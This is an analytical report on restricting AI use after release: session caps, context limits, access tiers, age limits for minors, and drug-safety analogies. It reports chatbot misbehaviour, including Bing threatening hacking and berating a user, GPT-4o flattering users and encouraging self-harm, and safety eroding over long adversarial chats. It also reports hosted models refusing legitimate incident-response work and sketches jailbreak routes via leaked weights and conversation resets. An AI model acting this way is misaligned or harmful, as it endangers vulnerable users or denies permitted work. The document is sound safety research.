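# Restricting How AI Systems May Be Used After Release: Caps, Context Limits, Access Tiers and the Comparison with Drug Safety Programs

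## What it means to restrict the conditions of use

In February 2023 Microsoft limited conversations with the new chatbot in its Bing search engine to five exchanges per session and 50 per day. The Bing team told early users that very long sessions could confuse the underlying model, so the company shortened them.

A usage cap is one condition of use, which is any limit on who may use an AI system, for how long, how often, with what context or for what purpose. These limits don't change the model itself. In *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, Toh and Jain (2026) point out that debates about releasing AI treat two decisions as one: how capable a system may become, and who may obtain a given capability on what terms. Conditions of use belong to the second.

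Providers need restrictions on use because tests before release miss some risks. O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023), in *Deployment corrections*, give several reasons. Testing methods are young, and the range of possible uses is enormous. Some harms appear only when a model interacts with other systems or with people who intend to misuse it, and some build up over time. Users also find ways to get more out of a model after release, for instance by connecting it to outside tools or running it as an agent that works through tasks on its own, so the system in use can be more capable than the one the developer tested. *Deployment corrections* uses the term "deployment correction" for any step a developer takes to reduce risk from a released model, from blocking one user to shutting the model down.

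Conditions of use are only part of that range. Retraining changes the model's parameters, the numbers it learned in training, which changes its behavior for every user. An output filter leaves the parameters alone but screens each reply and blocks the dangerous ones. A session cap, by contrast, applies regardless of what the replies contain. Withdrawal removes the model altogether. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary code for providers of the most advanced models, makes the same distinctions. It lists filtering, fine-tuning a model to refuse certain requests, and staged access for vetted users as separate examples of safety mitigations. For a model whose risks are unacceptable, it treats usage restrictions as one option and withdrawal or recall as others.

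### The five groups of deployment corrections

O'Brien and colleagues sort corrections into four kinds of restriction (by user, frequency, capability or feature, and use case) and shutdown.

User restrictions block particular people or groups, or admit only those on an approved list. OpenAI, for example, once blocked access from Italy. Frequency restrictions limit how many prompts a user may send in a given time, or how many people or applications may use the model at all. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) reports that Anthropic allows Tier 1 customers 50 requests per minute and Tier 4 customers 4,000.

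Restrictions by capability or feature reduce what the system can do. For example, a provider can shrink the context window, which is the amount of text a model can use when it produces a reply. With a smaller window, the model can no longer use the earlier parts of a long conversation. Restrictions by use case prohibit certain applications, such as self-driving cars, where a failure could do serious damage. To apply them, the provider has to know something about its customers, because the same request can come from a hobbyist or a carmaker.

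Shutdown can mean anything from pulling a model off the market to destroying it. Microsoft shut down its chatbot Tay after 16 hours because of its toxic output, and Meta pulled its model Galactica after three days because it produced false information. Neither system had been available long enough for other businesses to build on it, and O'Brien and colleagues worry that companies will be more hesitant to shut down models in future.

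The taxonomy includes measures that are not conditions of use, and some groups contain both kinds. The capability group includes output filters and attempts to train a dangerous ability out of a model, and the use-case group includes "narrowing" a model by fine-tuning it for a single application. Apart from these and shutdown, the measures in the taxonomy are conditions of use. The main ones fall into the groups as follows.

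| Condition of use | What the provider limits | Group |
|---|---|---|
| Session cap | Turns or minutes in one conversation, after which the user must stop or start afresh | Capability or feature |
| Context limit | Earlier text, or memory of past conversations, that reaches the model | Capability or feature |
| Request quota | Requests per account in a set period | Frequency |
| Access tier | The capability open to users who meet stated conditions, such as proof of identity and profession | User, combined with capability or use case |
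| Age limit | Use by people below a given age, which the provider establishes from a document or an estimate | User |

A session cap limits how much earlier conversation the system can draw on, rather than how often someone can use it, even though the cap is counted in turns (a turn is one user message and the system's reply). Someone who reached Bing's limit of five turns could open a new topic at once, but Bing cleared the earlier conversation. O'Brien and colleagues accordingly list session resets beside smaller context windows, as two ways of getting a similar effect. The same Bing announcement also set a limit of 50 turns per day, which did restrict frequency of use.

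Access tiers combine limits on who may use a model with limits on what they may do with it. O'Brien and colleagues give the example of a laboratory that lets outside auditors fine-tune a model and use it for any purpose, while other users get the model without those two permissions. *Model Access should be a Key Concern in AI Governance* (Kembery, Bucknall and Simpson, 2024) offers useful terms for describing a tier, which matches an "access group" to an "access style". An access group is a set of people with particular needs or permissions, and an access style is what they may do with some part of the model, such as drawing outputs from it or modifying it.

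### Why enforcement needs a host

All of these restrictions depend on who runs the computers. The provider, or a cloud company working with it, controls the machines that run a hosted model. Users send text over the internet and get a reply. Every request passes through the host's software before it reaches the model, and that software, rather than the model's parameters, holds the request counter and the list of approved customers. It checks the account, counts the requests, limits how much of the earlier conversation is passed along, and rejects anything over the limit.

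AI providers already have the means to restrict use. Ansari examined the documentation of Amazon's Bedrock service, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google's Vertex AI, and found that all four control access by account and publish numerical limits on requests. A customer who exceeds a limit gets a standard error message. Under its usage policy, Anthropic can also slow a customer's access, then suspend it, then end it. Providers use rate limits every day for billing and sharing out capacity, so they can often add a safety restriction by changing a setting. Ansari cautions that a mechanism in production can still fail against an opponent it was not built for.

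The developer of an open-weight model publishes its parameters, also called weights, for anyone to download. Whoever runs a copy also runs the software around it, and decides how long conversations can be and how many requests to allow. Toh and Jain list what a host can do (monitor use, limit rates, revoke access, update safeguards, discontinue the model) and conclude that the developer loses all of these powers over every downloaded copy. O'Brien and colleagues exclude open-weight models from their framework for the same reason, calling the restrictions "largely unenforceable" on them. A license can still forbid certain uses, but the developer cannot directly see what the licensee does.

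*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) compares two OpenAI releases. In April 2025 OpenAI updated its hosted model GPT-4o. Outside evaluators found the new version excessively flattering and prone to encouraging self-harm, and OpenAI restored the previous one. OpenAI cannot do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than three million downloads a month. It could stop distributing the model, but existing copies would keep working.

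Some influence over downloadable models remains. Websites that host them can remove a model, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes as a significant barrier to many casual malicious users, though motivated ones can find a copy elsewhere. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) suggests that developers watch for abuse of comparable hosted systems and infer from it what people are probably doing with the downloaded ones. This may help developers understand misuse, but it doesn't let them cap anyone's session. A company that offers an open-weight model as an online service can impose conditions on its customers, but they can switch to another service that offers the same model or run it themselves.

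Downloadable models can also weaken the restrictions on hosted ones. In a scenario that O'Brien and colleagues invented to test their framework, someone leaks the weights of a strong model, and people use it to write prompts that get past a rival company's filters. The rival considers limiting its own model to approved customers, but decides to withdraw it entirely because the leaked model is good enough at hacking to break into those customers' accounts.

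### Restrictions at release and restrictions added later

A provider can set a condition of use when it releases a model or add one after something has gone wrong. Adding one later takes away something users already had, but the controls work in much the same way. The term "condition of use" covers both cases because providers tighten and loosen the same controls over time. O'Brien and colleagues say that a developer can impose approved lists at deployment or retroactively. The European Commission code's examples of mitigation include starting with narrow access and widening it as evidence comes in from the market.

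In another scenario, a company loosens and tightens an hourly limit on customers' prompts without changing the model. Few people had thought of the limit as a safety measure, and the company raises it after a long period of safe use. The higher limit suddenly makes autonomous agents built on the model practical, where before they stalled a few minutes into each hour. Journalists then discover that such agents are running a campaign to destabilize a small country's government. The company restores the hourly limit for everyone except pre-approved customers in safety-critical work, such as emergency services. It lifts the restored limit some months later, after identifying the culprits and adding more tracking.

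In *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*, the Associated Press reporter Matt O'Brien (2026) describes how a US government directive in June 2026 barred foreign nationals from using two new Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, within days of their launch. The directive restricted only one group of users, but Anthropic complied by taking both models offline. On June 26 the government allowed it to bring Mythos 5 back for a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. OpenAI said the same day that its new model, GPT-5.6 Sol, would go at first only to customers the government had approved, with broader availability to follow within weeks.

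### Three questions for every restriction

Judging a restriction means asking whether it reduces harm, how much it burdens legitimate users, and how easily people can evade it. The answers depend on each other, as the case of Grok shows. The image tools of Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, were at first free on the social network X within daily limits. In early January 2026, users used them to make sexualized images of real women and children. *Lawmakers and victims criticize the choice to limit Grok's AI image generation* (Nolan, 2026) reports a 24-hour analysis by the researcher Genevieve Oh, who found Grok producing roughly 6,700 sexually suggestive or "nudifying" images per hour. On January 9, xAI limited image generation on X to paying subscribers.

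The subscriber limit took the feature away from most users, whether or not they had misused it, and was easy to evade. Bloomberg's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026) reports that the standalone Grok app still made pictures for people without a subscription, and the deepfake expert Henry Ajder told Nolan that people could give false details or use temporary payment methods. The benefit is harder to judge without a second count like Oh's. A payment card on file may help identify an offender, and that prospect may deter some people. Yet Ashley St. Clair, one of the women targeted, said that many of the accounts involved were already verified, and a subscriber limit would not have stopped those. Bloomberg's *XAI Blocks Grok From Making Sexualized Images of Real People* (2026) reports that within a week xAI had blocked all users on X, including subscribers, from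 making edits that put real people in revealing clothing. This second measure restricted content, which conceded a good deal to critics of the first.

Evasion reduces the benefit of a restriction without reducing the burden on honest users. Suppose a restriction would prevent 100 harmful uses if everyone complied, but the people behind 80 of them find a way around it. It now prevents only 20. Honest users may bear more of the burden than anyone else, since they have the least reason to evade the restriction.

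Legitimate users do sometimes go elsewhere, though. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) describes what happened after an autonomous agent broke into parts of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for download. The response team had more than 17,000 recorded attacker events to analyze and first tried hosted frontier models, which refused requests containing real attack commands. The team finished the analysis by running GLM 5.2 on its own machines. The team was blocked by a safeguard on content rather than a condition of use, but conditions of use can hinder defenders in the same way and lead them to switch models too. Substitution, the move to another account, product or model that allows the same use, is also open to attackers.

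Evidence on all three questions is thin for AI. In 2024 Kembery and colleagues found that the case for or against different forms of access generally rested on theoretical risks and benefits, with little data to support it. Drug regulation offers a longer record of selling a risky product under conditions. According to LaCivita's *Overview of Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategies (REMS) for Health Care Providers*, US programs of this kind date back to the 1980s, when one aimed to prevent pregnancies among users of the acne drug Accutane. Two other drugs, Lotronex and Tysabri, left the market and later returned under risk-management plans. Since a 2007 law, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has been able to require a Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategy, or REMS, before or after it approves a drug. Without one, according to the FDA's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs) about REMS*,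 these drugs would never reach patients or would have to leave the market. A REMS doesn't change the drug, just as a session cap doesn't change the model. Instead, prescribers, pharmacies and clinics apply the controls. Once a patient takes a tablet home, its use is as hard to control as that of a downloaded model, but the patient has to come back for the next prescription, and a REMS can require a laboratory test before the refill.

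## Limits on conversation length, context and memory

### The Bing caps

Microsoft limited Bing conversations in February 2023 after a run of embarrassing transcripts. Engadget's *Microsoft limits Bing conversations to prevent disturbing chatbot responses* describes some of them. In one, the chatbot reportedly told the New York Times columnist Kevin Roose that it wanted to hack into computers and spread misinformation. It also said that it loved him and that he was unhappy in his marriage. In another, posted on Reddit, Bing kept saying that the year was still 2022, so the film *Avatar: The Way of Water* could not be out yet. It told the user "You have not been a good user" for disagreeing.

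After reviewing the first week, the Bing team linked repetitive and off-tone replies to sessions of 15 or more questions. It suspected that very long sessions could confuse the model about which question it was answering, and that the model sometimes copied the user's tone. The tone problem took a lot of prompting, so the team expected most users never to encounter it. A few users had kept a session going for two hours, and some were chatting for entertainment, which Microsoft hadn't fully foreseen. The team was then considering a tool for clearing the conversation rather than a cap. Users also reported errors not obviously related to length, such as wrong answers to financial calculations, according to Fortune (2023).

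The five-turn cap came on February 17, and the Bing team supported it with two usage figures. The vast majority of users found their answer within five turns, and only about 1% of conversations had 50 or more messages. These figures suggest that the cap would inconvenience few people, but they don't show how often Bing misbehaved at different points in a conversation, so they give no reason to prefer a cap of five turns to one of twelve.

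The limit met a backlash on social media (Windows Central, *Microsoft raises chat limits on Bing, plans to increase cap even further*), and Microsoft began loosening it the following week. It next raised the session cap to eight turns (gHacks, *Microsoft pumps Bing Chat sessions to 8 turns*), then to ten (Digital Trends, 2023), and in June to 30 (Windows Central, *Bing Chat increases turn limit to 30*).

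| Date in 2023 | Turns per session | Turns per day |
|---|---|---|
| February 17 | 5 | 50 |
| The following week | 6 | 60 |
| February 24 | 6 | 100 |
| Between February 24 and March 8 | 8 | 100 |
| March 8 | 10 | 120 |
| June 1 | 30 | 300 |

Engineers were changing the system during the same weeks. According to gHacks, Bing had been mixing up the user's questions, the search results and its own answers, and a new tagging system helped it keep them apart. Neowin's *Bing Chat now supports 100 daily turns in Microsoft's latest update* quotes Microsoft's Mikhail Parakhin describing revised standing instructions for Bing as a prerequisite for raising the turn limit. Microsoft also added a turn counter so users could see when a session was about to end. The cap seems to have been a stopgap while engineers worked on the underlying fault. But because the caps and the repairs changed together, we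 can't tell from this history how much each contributed.

Microsoft's *The new Bing* (April 2023) describes an automated test in which a chatbot played hypothetical users, following templates written by experts. GPT-4 then labeled the conversations for harmful content, under guidelines that the team had refined until the labels largely agreed with human ones. Microsoft could have measured how the rate of harm changed with conversation length by running this test with caps of 5, 15 and 30 turns. The document lists the turn limit as a remedy for "conversational drift", but the passage on it gives no figure for its effect.

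### How earlier replies affect later ones

Conversation length can matter because the model bases each reply on the earlier ones. When a user sends a message, the host's software typically sends the model the whole conversation so far, including the model's own replies. If the fourth reply partly grants a request, the model writes the fifth from a text that includes that concession. Small concessions can build up this way, even if no single message looks alarming.

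Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, measured how often a model's earlier replies make its later ones worse in ordinary use. They took 150 real conversations from WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT logs, and had GPT-5.2 answer the users' follow-up messages. A second model flagged any answer that went wrong because of an earlier reply. It flagged 104 of 729 answers (14.3%), spread over 39% of the conversations. The most common fault was continuing the content or style of an earlier reply after the user had asked for something else. In one case, with a smaller model, a user asked for a reflection on a piece of code and got another version of the code.

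The researchers then tested whether the length of the earlier text caused the fault. For 96 of the flagged answers, they replaced every earlier reply with unrelated text of the same length, such as Wikipedia passages, and generated the answer again. The fault disappeared in all 96 cases. Because the team re-ran only flagged answers, some faults might have disappeared on any second attempt, but chance alone is unlikely to explain all 96. The content of the earlier replies seems to have mattered more than their length.

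*EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a study of undesirable behavior in chatbots, cites an experiment by Laban and colleagues in which models' performance on a task fell by 39% on average when the instructions were spread over several turns. Huang and colleagues repeated part of that experiment with math problems and found that deleting the model's old replies recovered some of the lost accuracy. Often the model had guessed a missing detail early and then treated the guess as fact.

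Models cope well with some kinds of long conversation. In *Quantifying Laziness, Decoding Suboptimality, and Context Degradation in Large Language Models*, Ma and Liu (2025) gave models 12 facts and rules to remember, then added 400 to 800 words of irrelevant or contradictory text at every turn, for up to 200 turns. The models remembered the key facts far better than the researchers had expected. Forgetting is therefore probably not the main problem with long chats, at least while the conversation fits in the context window. But a model may remember a rule and still stop following it under pressure, which a test of recall can't detect.

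### Safety under pressure from a persistent user

In August 2025, after the parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine sued OpenAI over his suicide, a company spokesperson said that its safeguards "can sometimes become less reliable in long interactions", according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Admits Safety Controls ‘Degrade,’ As Wrongful Death Lawsuit Grabs Headlines*. Information Age quotes the company's example, in which ChatGPT refers a user to a crisis line the first time they bring up suicide, yet much later in the same conversation gives a reply that its safeguards should have prevented.

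*Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (Salmani and Lewis, 2026) reports the longest test of this kind. Salmani and Lewis tested three open-weight models with two harmful requests, one for specialized medical advice and the other for dangerous information about weapons. A second copy of each model played a user who kept pursuing the same request, and a safety classifier, Llama Guard 4, labeled every reply safe or unsafe. The conversations ran to a depth of 101, counting messages from both sides, so the longest contain 51 replies, or about 51 turns as Microsoft counts them.

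In the short version of the experiment, both sides produced two alternative messages at every step, which gave 2,048 possible conversations of six replies each. The researchers repeated this ten times. In the long version, they followed single conversations to the end, 2,500 for each model and request. The share of safe replies fell in every case.

| Model | Request | First reply | Sixth reply | 51st reply |
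|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | Medical | 90% | 46% | 28% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Weapons | 100% | 55% | 38% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Medical | 100% | 43% | 22% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Weapons | 100% | 61% | 44% |
| Gemma-4-26B | Medical | 85% | 38% | 15% |
| Gemma-4-26B | Weapons | 100% | 52% | 36% |

The decline happens early, which limits how much of it session caps can prevent. Safety started to fall at around the second reply, and between two thirds and three quarters of the total drop had happened by the sixth. A cap of 30 turns, like Bing's in June 2023, would have allowed nearly all of the decline, and even a cap of five would have ended the conversation only after much of it had happened. The multi-turn test in *EUDAIMONIA* also uses short conversations. They are WildChat logs of two to five turns in which ChatGPT's first reply broke no requirement but a later one did. All of them would fit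 within Bing's original limit.

Salmani and Lewis don't attribute the worsening replies to length alone, because the number of turns, the user's accumulated demands and the model's own concessions all grow together, and the experiment doesn't separate them. Over time the simulated user's messages became milder, and a classifier rated around half or more of them safe in much of the later conversation, yet the model's replies kept getting worse. If only the latest message mattered, the replies should have improved. But a user can still pursue a harmful aim through mild messages, and the classifier may miss that.

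The numbers come from two requests, three fairly small models and one automated judge. The first-reply rates in the short experiment also rest on few cases, because each set of conversations opens with only two alternative replies. A rate of "100%" there means 20 safe replies out of 20. The study shows that safety can collapse under sustained pressure, but it doesn't measure how often this happens to ordinary users, most of whom aren't pursuing a harmful aim through 51 turns.

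### Users who are already vulnerable

A vulnerable user may have no harmful aim. *AI Psychosis* (Shimgekar, Gunda and colleagues, 2026) studied whether long conversations strengthen language that suggests delusions, such as talk of being watched or of the world being fake. Experimenting on people at risk would be dangerous, so the researchers simulated them. They collected the Reddit posts of 1,166 people who had posted at least 100 times in forums about psychosis-like experiences, and matched them with people from forums on subjects such as cooking and engineering. A language model used five of each person's posts to imitate their style, then chatted for 34 turns with GPT-5 or one of two smaller models.

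The researchers scored each turn from 0 to 1 with a classifier they had trained to recognize delusion-related posts. The score rose by an average of 0.018 to 0.021 per turn for the simulated at-risk users, depending on the model, and fell by 0.012 to 0.014 per turn for the comparison group. The increase was steepest for doubts about whether reality is real. The chatbots tended to engage with such ideas, for instance by mentioning that some philosophers take simulation theories seriously, when a more cautious reply would have turned the conversation toward something neutral.

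Then the researchers gave the chatbot the user's current score at every turn. The slope for at-risk users turned negative (−0.017 to −0.019), about as steep as the comparison group's. The conversations were as long as before, which suggests that a long conversation need not make matters worse if the model has a signal that something is wrong. A universal cap would also have shortened the comparison group's conversations, in which the score was already falling.

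These simulated conversations were all between language models, which may reinforce each other's habits in a way that a real person would interrupt by losing interest or going to sleep. The score measures resemblance to certain Reddit posts, and Shimgekar and colleagues say it is not a clinical measure. They describe the simulations as stress tests, which seems the right way to treat them.

### Risk per turn and risk per conversation

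Whether a cap reduces harm depends on how the risk changes from one turn to the next. Let h_t be the chance that the model gives its first harmful reply at turn t, provided it has given none before. A conversation of T turns stays safe only if it gets through every turn without a failure. The chance of that is the product of all the (1 − h_t), so:

Risk over T turns = 1 − (1 − h_1) × (1 − h_2) × … × (1 − h_T)

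Suppose, for illustration, that h_t = 0.0002t, so the risk of failure rises from 0.02% at the first turn to 1% at the fiftieth. A single 50-turn conversation then has about a 23% chance of failure. If the user spreads the same 50 turns over ten five-turn conversations, and the risk resets at the start of each, the chance of any failure is about 3%. Caps between five and 50 turns give chances between these two.

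| How the user spends 50 turns | Chance of at least one failure |
|---|---|
| One conversation of 50 turns | 23% |
| Two of 25 turns | 12% |
| Five of 10 turns | 5% |
| Ten of 5 turns | 3% |

If the risk is the same at every turn, say 0.5%, then 50 turns carry a total risk of about 22% however the user divides them into sessions, because the formula multiplies the same 50 factors. A session cap then reduces harm only if it makes people chat less.

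Splitting a long conversation into short ones can even increase the total risk. If the risk of failure is 1% in each of the first five turns, when the model has little information about the user, and 0.1% in each later turn, one conversation of 50 turns has about a 9% chance of at least one failure. Ten conversations of five turns have about a 39% chance between them, because every turn carries the higher risk. This could happen when the danger lies in the user's situation and the model needs several messages to recognize it.

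The published tests don't settle which pattern is typical. *SaFeR-Steer* (2026), a paper on training models that handle images as well as text, estimates the share of conversations with no unsafe reply through turn eight, which is the product in the formula. It also warns that later turns in its tests carry stronger attacks, so the drop in safety reflects both the length of the conversation and the attacker's growing skill. This matters for a cap because a reset removes the model's earlier concessions, but an attacker who has learned which wording works still knows it afterwards, so the risk doesn't return to its starting level.

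Salmani and Lewis's percentages can't be used directly in the formula either, because they cover all replies at a given depth, including those in conversations that had already failed, whereas h_t covers only first failures. Their first-reply figures do suggest what an attacker might gain by starting new conversations. GPT-OSS-20B gave an unsafe first reply to the medical request about 10% of the time. If attempts were independent, ten new conversations would produce at least one unsafe first reply about 65% of the time, without any long conversation. The models refused weapons requests more consistently, so an attacker would have more need of a long conversation for those.

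### What each kind of limit removes

Providers can limit conversation history in several ways, which are easy to confuse because users often encounter them together. Bing's session cap, for example, came with a forced reset.

| Limit | What it removes | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Turn cap | Any turn beyond the limit | The whole conversation up to the limit |
| Smaller context window | The oldest text, once the conversation outgrows the window | The most recent messages and replies |
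| Forced reset | The whole current conversation | Memory of other conversations, if the product has one |
| Disabled memory | Information from other conversations | The whole current conversation |

A turn cap by itself has no effect until the last permitted turn, so it does not protect against a model that gives in on the third turn. It is also only as effective as the reset that follows. If the user can paste the old conversation into the new one, the model receives the same text as before, including its earlier concessions.

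A smaller context window lets the conversation go on indefinitely, but the user's earliest messages drop out first, and the user may not notice. Those messages might be small talk, or they might include a mention of suicidal thoughts. The most recent replies stay in the window, so any bad pattern in them carries forward.

Disabling memory stops an AI system from carrying a user's past disclosures, or a pattern of flattery built around them, into the next conversation, but it does not change a long session. OpenAI's parental controls let a parent turn off memory and chat history on a teenager's account.

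Huang and colleagues provide the best evidence on how such limits affect answer quality. Using four models and real conversations, they compared answers based on the full history with answers based on reduced versions of it, and had another model, GPT-5, judge which were better. Deleting everything before the current message, as a reset would, made the answers substantially worse. Keeping only the last exchange, which resembles a very small context window, often worked about as well as keeping the full history. Replacing each of the model's old replies with a one-sentence summary worked best, and often produced better answers than the full history. Of the follow-up messages, 36.4% needed no history.

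A full reset therefore discards more than necessary. Huang and colleagues also tried deleting the model's replies while keeping the user's messages, which reduced quality modestly. This approach is appealing for safety because it would remove the model's concessions and keep anything worrying the user had written. But it would also keep an attacker's repeated demands. The judge in these experiments assessed whether answers were clear, accurate and on topic, and the experiments did not test whether the model would go back to refusing dangerous requests.

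### Warning signs that a reset erases

The case for keeping conversation history is strongest when danger becomes clear only gradually. A question about medicines that looks ordinary in a new conversation may alarm someone who knows what the same person wrote the day before. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026) describes a system built for such cases. A model trained for safety reasoning writes "safety summaries", short factual notes about earlier signs of risk. ChatGPT keeps the notes for a limited time and uses them only when they are relevant to a serious safety concern. OpenAI keeps them separate from the memory used to personalize replies. It also trained ChatGPT to use the notes to respond more carefully, for example by withholding details or calming the conversation down.

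OpenAI tested its updates on conversations designed to resemble high-risk situations and counted how often the model gave the intended safe response. In long single conversations, safe responses rose by 50% for suicide and self-harm and 16% for harm to others. Across separate conversations, with GPT-5.5 Instant, they rose by 39% for suicide and self-harm and 52% for harm to others.

Those percentages are hard to interpret because the post doesn't give the starting rates. If "improved by 50%" is a relative change, it could mean that safe replies rose from 20% to 30%, leaving 70% unsafe, or from 60% to 90%, leaving 10% unsafe. The results also combine the effects of new training and the use of earlier context, so they don't show how much the summaries contributed. OpenAI ran the tests itself and deliberately chose difficult cases.

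Even so, the results count against resets as a general safety measure. In the cross-conversation cases, the latest conversation may look harmless by itself, and ChatGPT did better when it could draw on the earlier ones. A forced reset without such notes removes that context. A user in distress could then start each new session with a model that has no record of the previous day's warning signs, which is the pattern in the formula where splitting a conversation raises the risk.

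Carrying history forward also has drawbacks. OpenAI's evaluators gave the summaries an average of 4.93 out of 5 for relevance to safety but 4.34 for factual accuracy, so some summaries presumably contain mistakes. A mistaken summary could make ChatGPT respond too cautiously to someone who has given it no reason to. OpenAI found that users had no meaningful preference between replies with and without the summaries in everyday chats. That is reassuring about the average user, but it doesn't show how a mistaken summary affects the rare person who has one.

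A system could combine the two approaches by clearing the model's old replies and keeping a short note of the user's warning signs. Huang and colleagues' success with one-sentence summaries suggests that this could preserve the quality of answers. The note would have to be selective, or it would bring back the text the reset was meant to remove.

Retraining can also reduce the need for any limit on length. OpenAI estimated in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) that its latest models stayed over 95% reliable in long conversations chosen because they were likely to cause failures. Such training makes h_t rise more slowly, so a cap can achieve less. This estimate also comes from OpenAI's internal tests, and h_t may rise differently for users with other kinds of problems. OpenAI says it has since been developing further evaluations that simulate extended conversations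 about mental health.

### Trials of caps and break reminders

No provider appears to have published a controlled test of a session cap. Such a test would randomly assign users to different caps and count harmful replies per person over several weeks. Counting per session would be misleading. In the example with a constant risk of 0.5% per turn, a 50-turn session fails 22% of the time and a five-turn session about 2.5%. A company that cut its sessions from 50 turns to five could therefore report a ninefold drop in the share of sessions that go wrong, even if users took as many turns as before and received just as many harmful replies. The test would also have to count harmful replies in users' new conversations and, as far as possible, on their second accounts.

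Reminders are a milder measure. OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) describes the break reminders that ChatGPT began showing during long sessions on August 4, 2025. A pop-up tells the user, "You've been chatting a while", and asks whether this is a good time for a break, but the user can click "Keep chatting". The reminder leaves the history in place and the model unchanged, so the next reply is just as risky as it would have been without the pop-up. It can reduce harm only if the user stops, or perhaps comes back in a better state of mind.

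OpenAI's announcement of break reminders gives no figures on whether people stop when they see one. The company said it would keep adjusting when and how the reminders appear. Its October 2025 post mentions the reminders alongside a 65% to 80% reduction in replies that fell short of its standards for mental health conversations, but OpenAI attributes that reduction to a model update.

Chatbots can also remind users that they are not talking to a human. MSUToday (2026), a Michigan State University publication, warns that such reminders may sadden people who get real comfort from a chatbot and already know it is artificial. It adds that users who know this still share intimate details, which can deepen their attachment. The warning may not apply to suggestions to take a break, which carry a different message. MSUToday's advice to think about timing probably does apply, since some of the longest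 sessions will involve people in crisis, and a cheerful pop-up could reach them at a bad moment. OpenAI could test for side effects by withholding the break reminder from a random share of users and comparing how long both groups stay, how soon they return and how they are doing some weeks later.

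## Time limits and age restrictions for minors

### How Character.AI moved from a limit to a ban

In late 2025 Character.AI went beyond reminders by first limiting teenagers' conversations with its chatbots and then no longer allowing them. The platform lets people create chatbot "characters" and talk with them. It grew quickly to more than 20 million users, many of them young, according to The Week's *How do teens really use AI companions* (2026).

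The pressure came largely from lawsuits. In October 2024, Megan Garcia of Florida sued Character.AI over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III. She blamed his long and intimate conversations with the company's chatbots (Dupré, 2026, *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*). Other families also sued, and one suit, in September 2025, concerned Juliana Peralta, who died by suicide at 13. By then, Character.AI had tried parental controls and stricter content filters.

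On October 29, 2025, Character.AI announced that users under 18 would lose "open-ended" chat with its characters by November 25. Until then, they could chat for up to two hours a day, and Fortune (2025) reports that this limit was to shrink over that period. The company planned to keep some other features for teenagers, such as making videos and stories with characters.

The transition lasted 27 days, and some teenagers took the loss of access badly. Newser's *Teens Are Mourning Their AI Chatbots* quotes one who wrote on Reddit, "I cried over it for days." Jodi Halpern, a bioethics professor at UC Berkeley, feared that some might harm themselves when access ended, and asked California to issue a public service announcement. In KQED's *AI Safety Expert Warns Parents to Watch Kids*, a Character.AI spokesperson said the company had consulted experts in teen online safety, cut the hours in advance,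 and given users lists of other teen forums and mental health resources.

It is unclear how much teenage use fell, because there seems to be no public count of how many teenagers stopped chatting, how many moved to another service and how many got past the age check. A year after the ban, Character.AI had more than 2.1 million US accounts registered to minors, out of more than 21 million, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Opposes Asset Sale of Character.AI Amid Child Safety Concerns* (2026). Those accounts may be dormant, or their owners may use only the remaining features. The figure also excludes minors who registered as adults.

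The Pew Research Center surveyed US teenagers in the autumn of 2025, just before Character.AI's ban, and found that 64% used chatbots. Only 9% used Character.AI, while 59% used ChatGPT. A teenager who lost access to a favorite character probably already knew of another chatbot, though not necessarily one that would play the same part.

It is just as hard to say whether the ban prevented harm. Giella notes in *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data* that Character.AI made other changes in 2026, including to how it monitors conversations and responds to users who mention suicide. A fall in dangerous conversations could come from any of these changes.

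### Enforcement, and what happens when the provider is sold

Kentucky's attorney general sued Character.AI on January 8, 2026, six weeks after the ban took effect. According to Bot Mutiny's *Kentucky Sues Character.AI and Its Founders Over Child Safety, Complaint Shows* (2026), the state alleged that until late 2025 the app accepted whatever birthdate a user typed in. The state also alleged that the new age checks don't work, which no court has ruled on. It made that claim "on information and belief", a legal phrase meaning that the plaintiff believes something without direct knowledge of it.

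In October 2026 the company filed for bankruptcy, citing high costs, potential legal liabilities and its dealings with regulators. The ban may have cost it revenue, but its finances were poor well before the ban. According to the chief executive's court declaration, as reported in Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026), the company spent $13.8 million a month on computing in 2024, while its total revenue never exceeded $5.3 million a month. The bankruptcy is therefore weak evidence that a provider can't afford to exclude minors.

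Character.AI's bankruptcy exposed a weakness of voluntary restrictions. A coalition of 40 attorneys general warned the bankruptcy court that the company's limits on minors were incomplete, that no one had compelled the company to adopt them, and that a buyer could reverse them, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026). On December 2 the company named a successful bidder for the platform. In its notice, *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), it promises that no accounts of under-18 users will transfer. The court has scheduled a hearing on the sale for December 7 and 8.

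That promise can cover only the accounts that the company knows belong to minors. If a 15-year-old registered as an adult and the age check missed it, their account would transfer along with the adults' accounts. A 15-year-old who registered honestly would presumably have to open a new account with the new owner, and could give a different birthdate when doing so.

### How a provider establishes age

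Age assurance usually proceeds in steps, from the least intrusive to the most.

The first is a declared age. It costs nothing, but almost anyone can get around it, as the guide to Character.AI on Hwb, the Welsh government's education website, warns. It still has some use, because a person who admits to being 14 is probably a minor.

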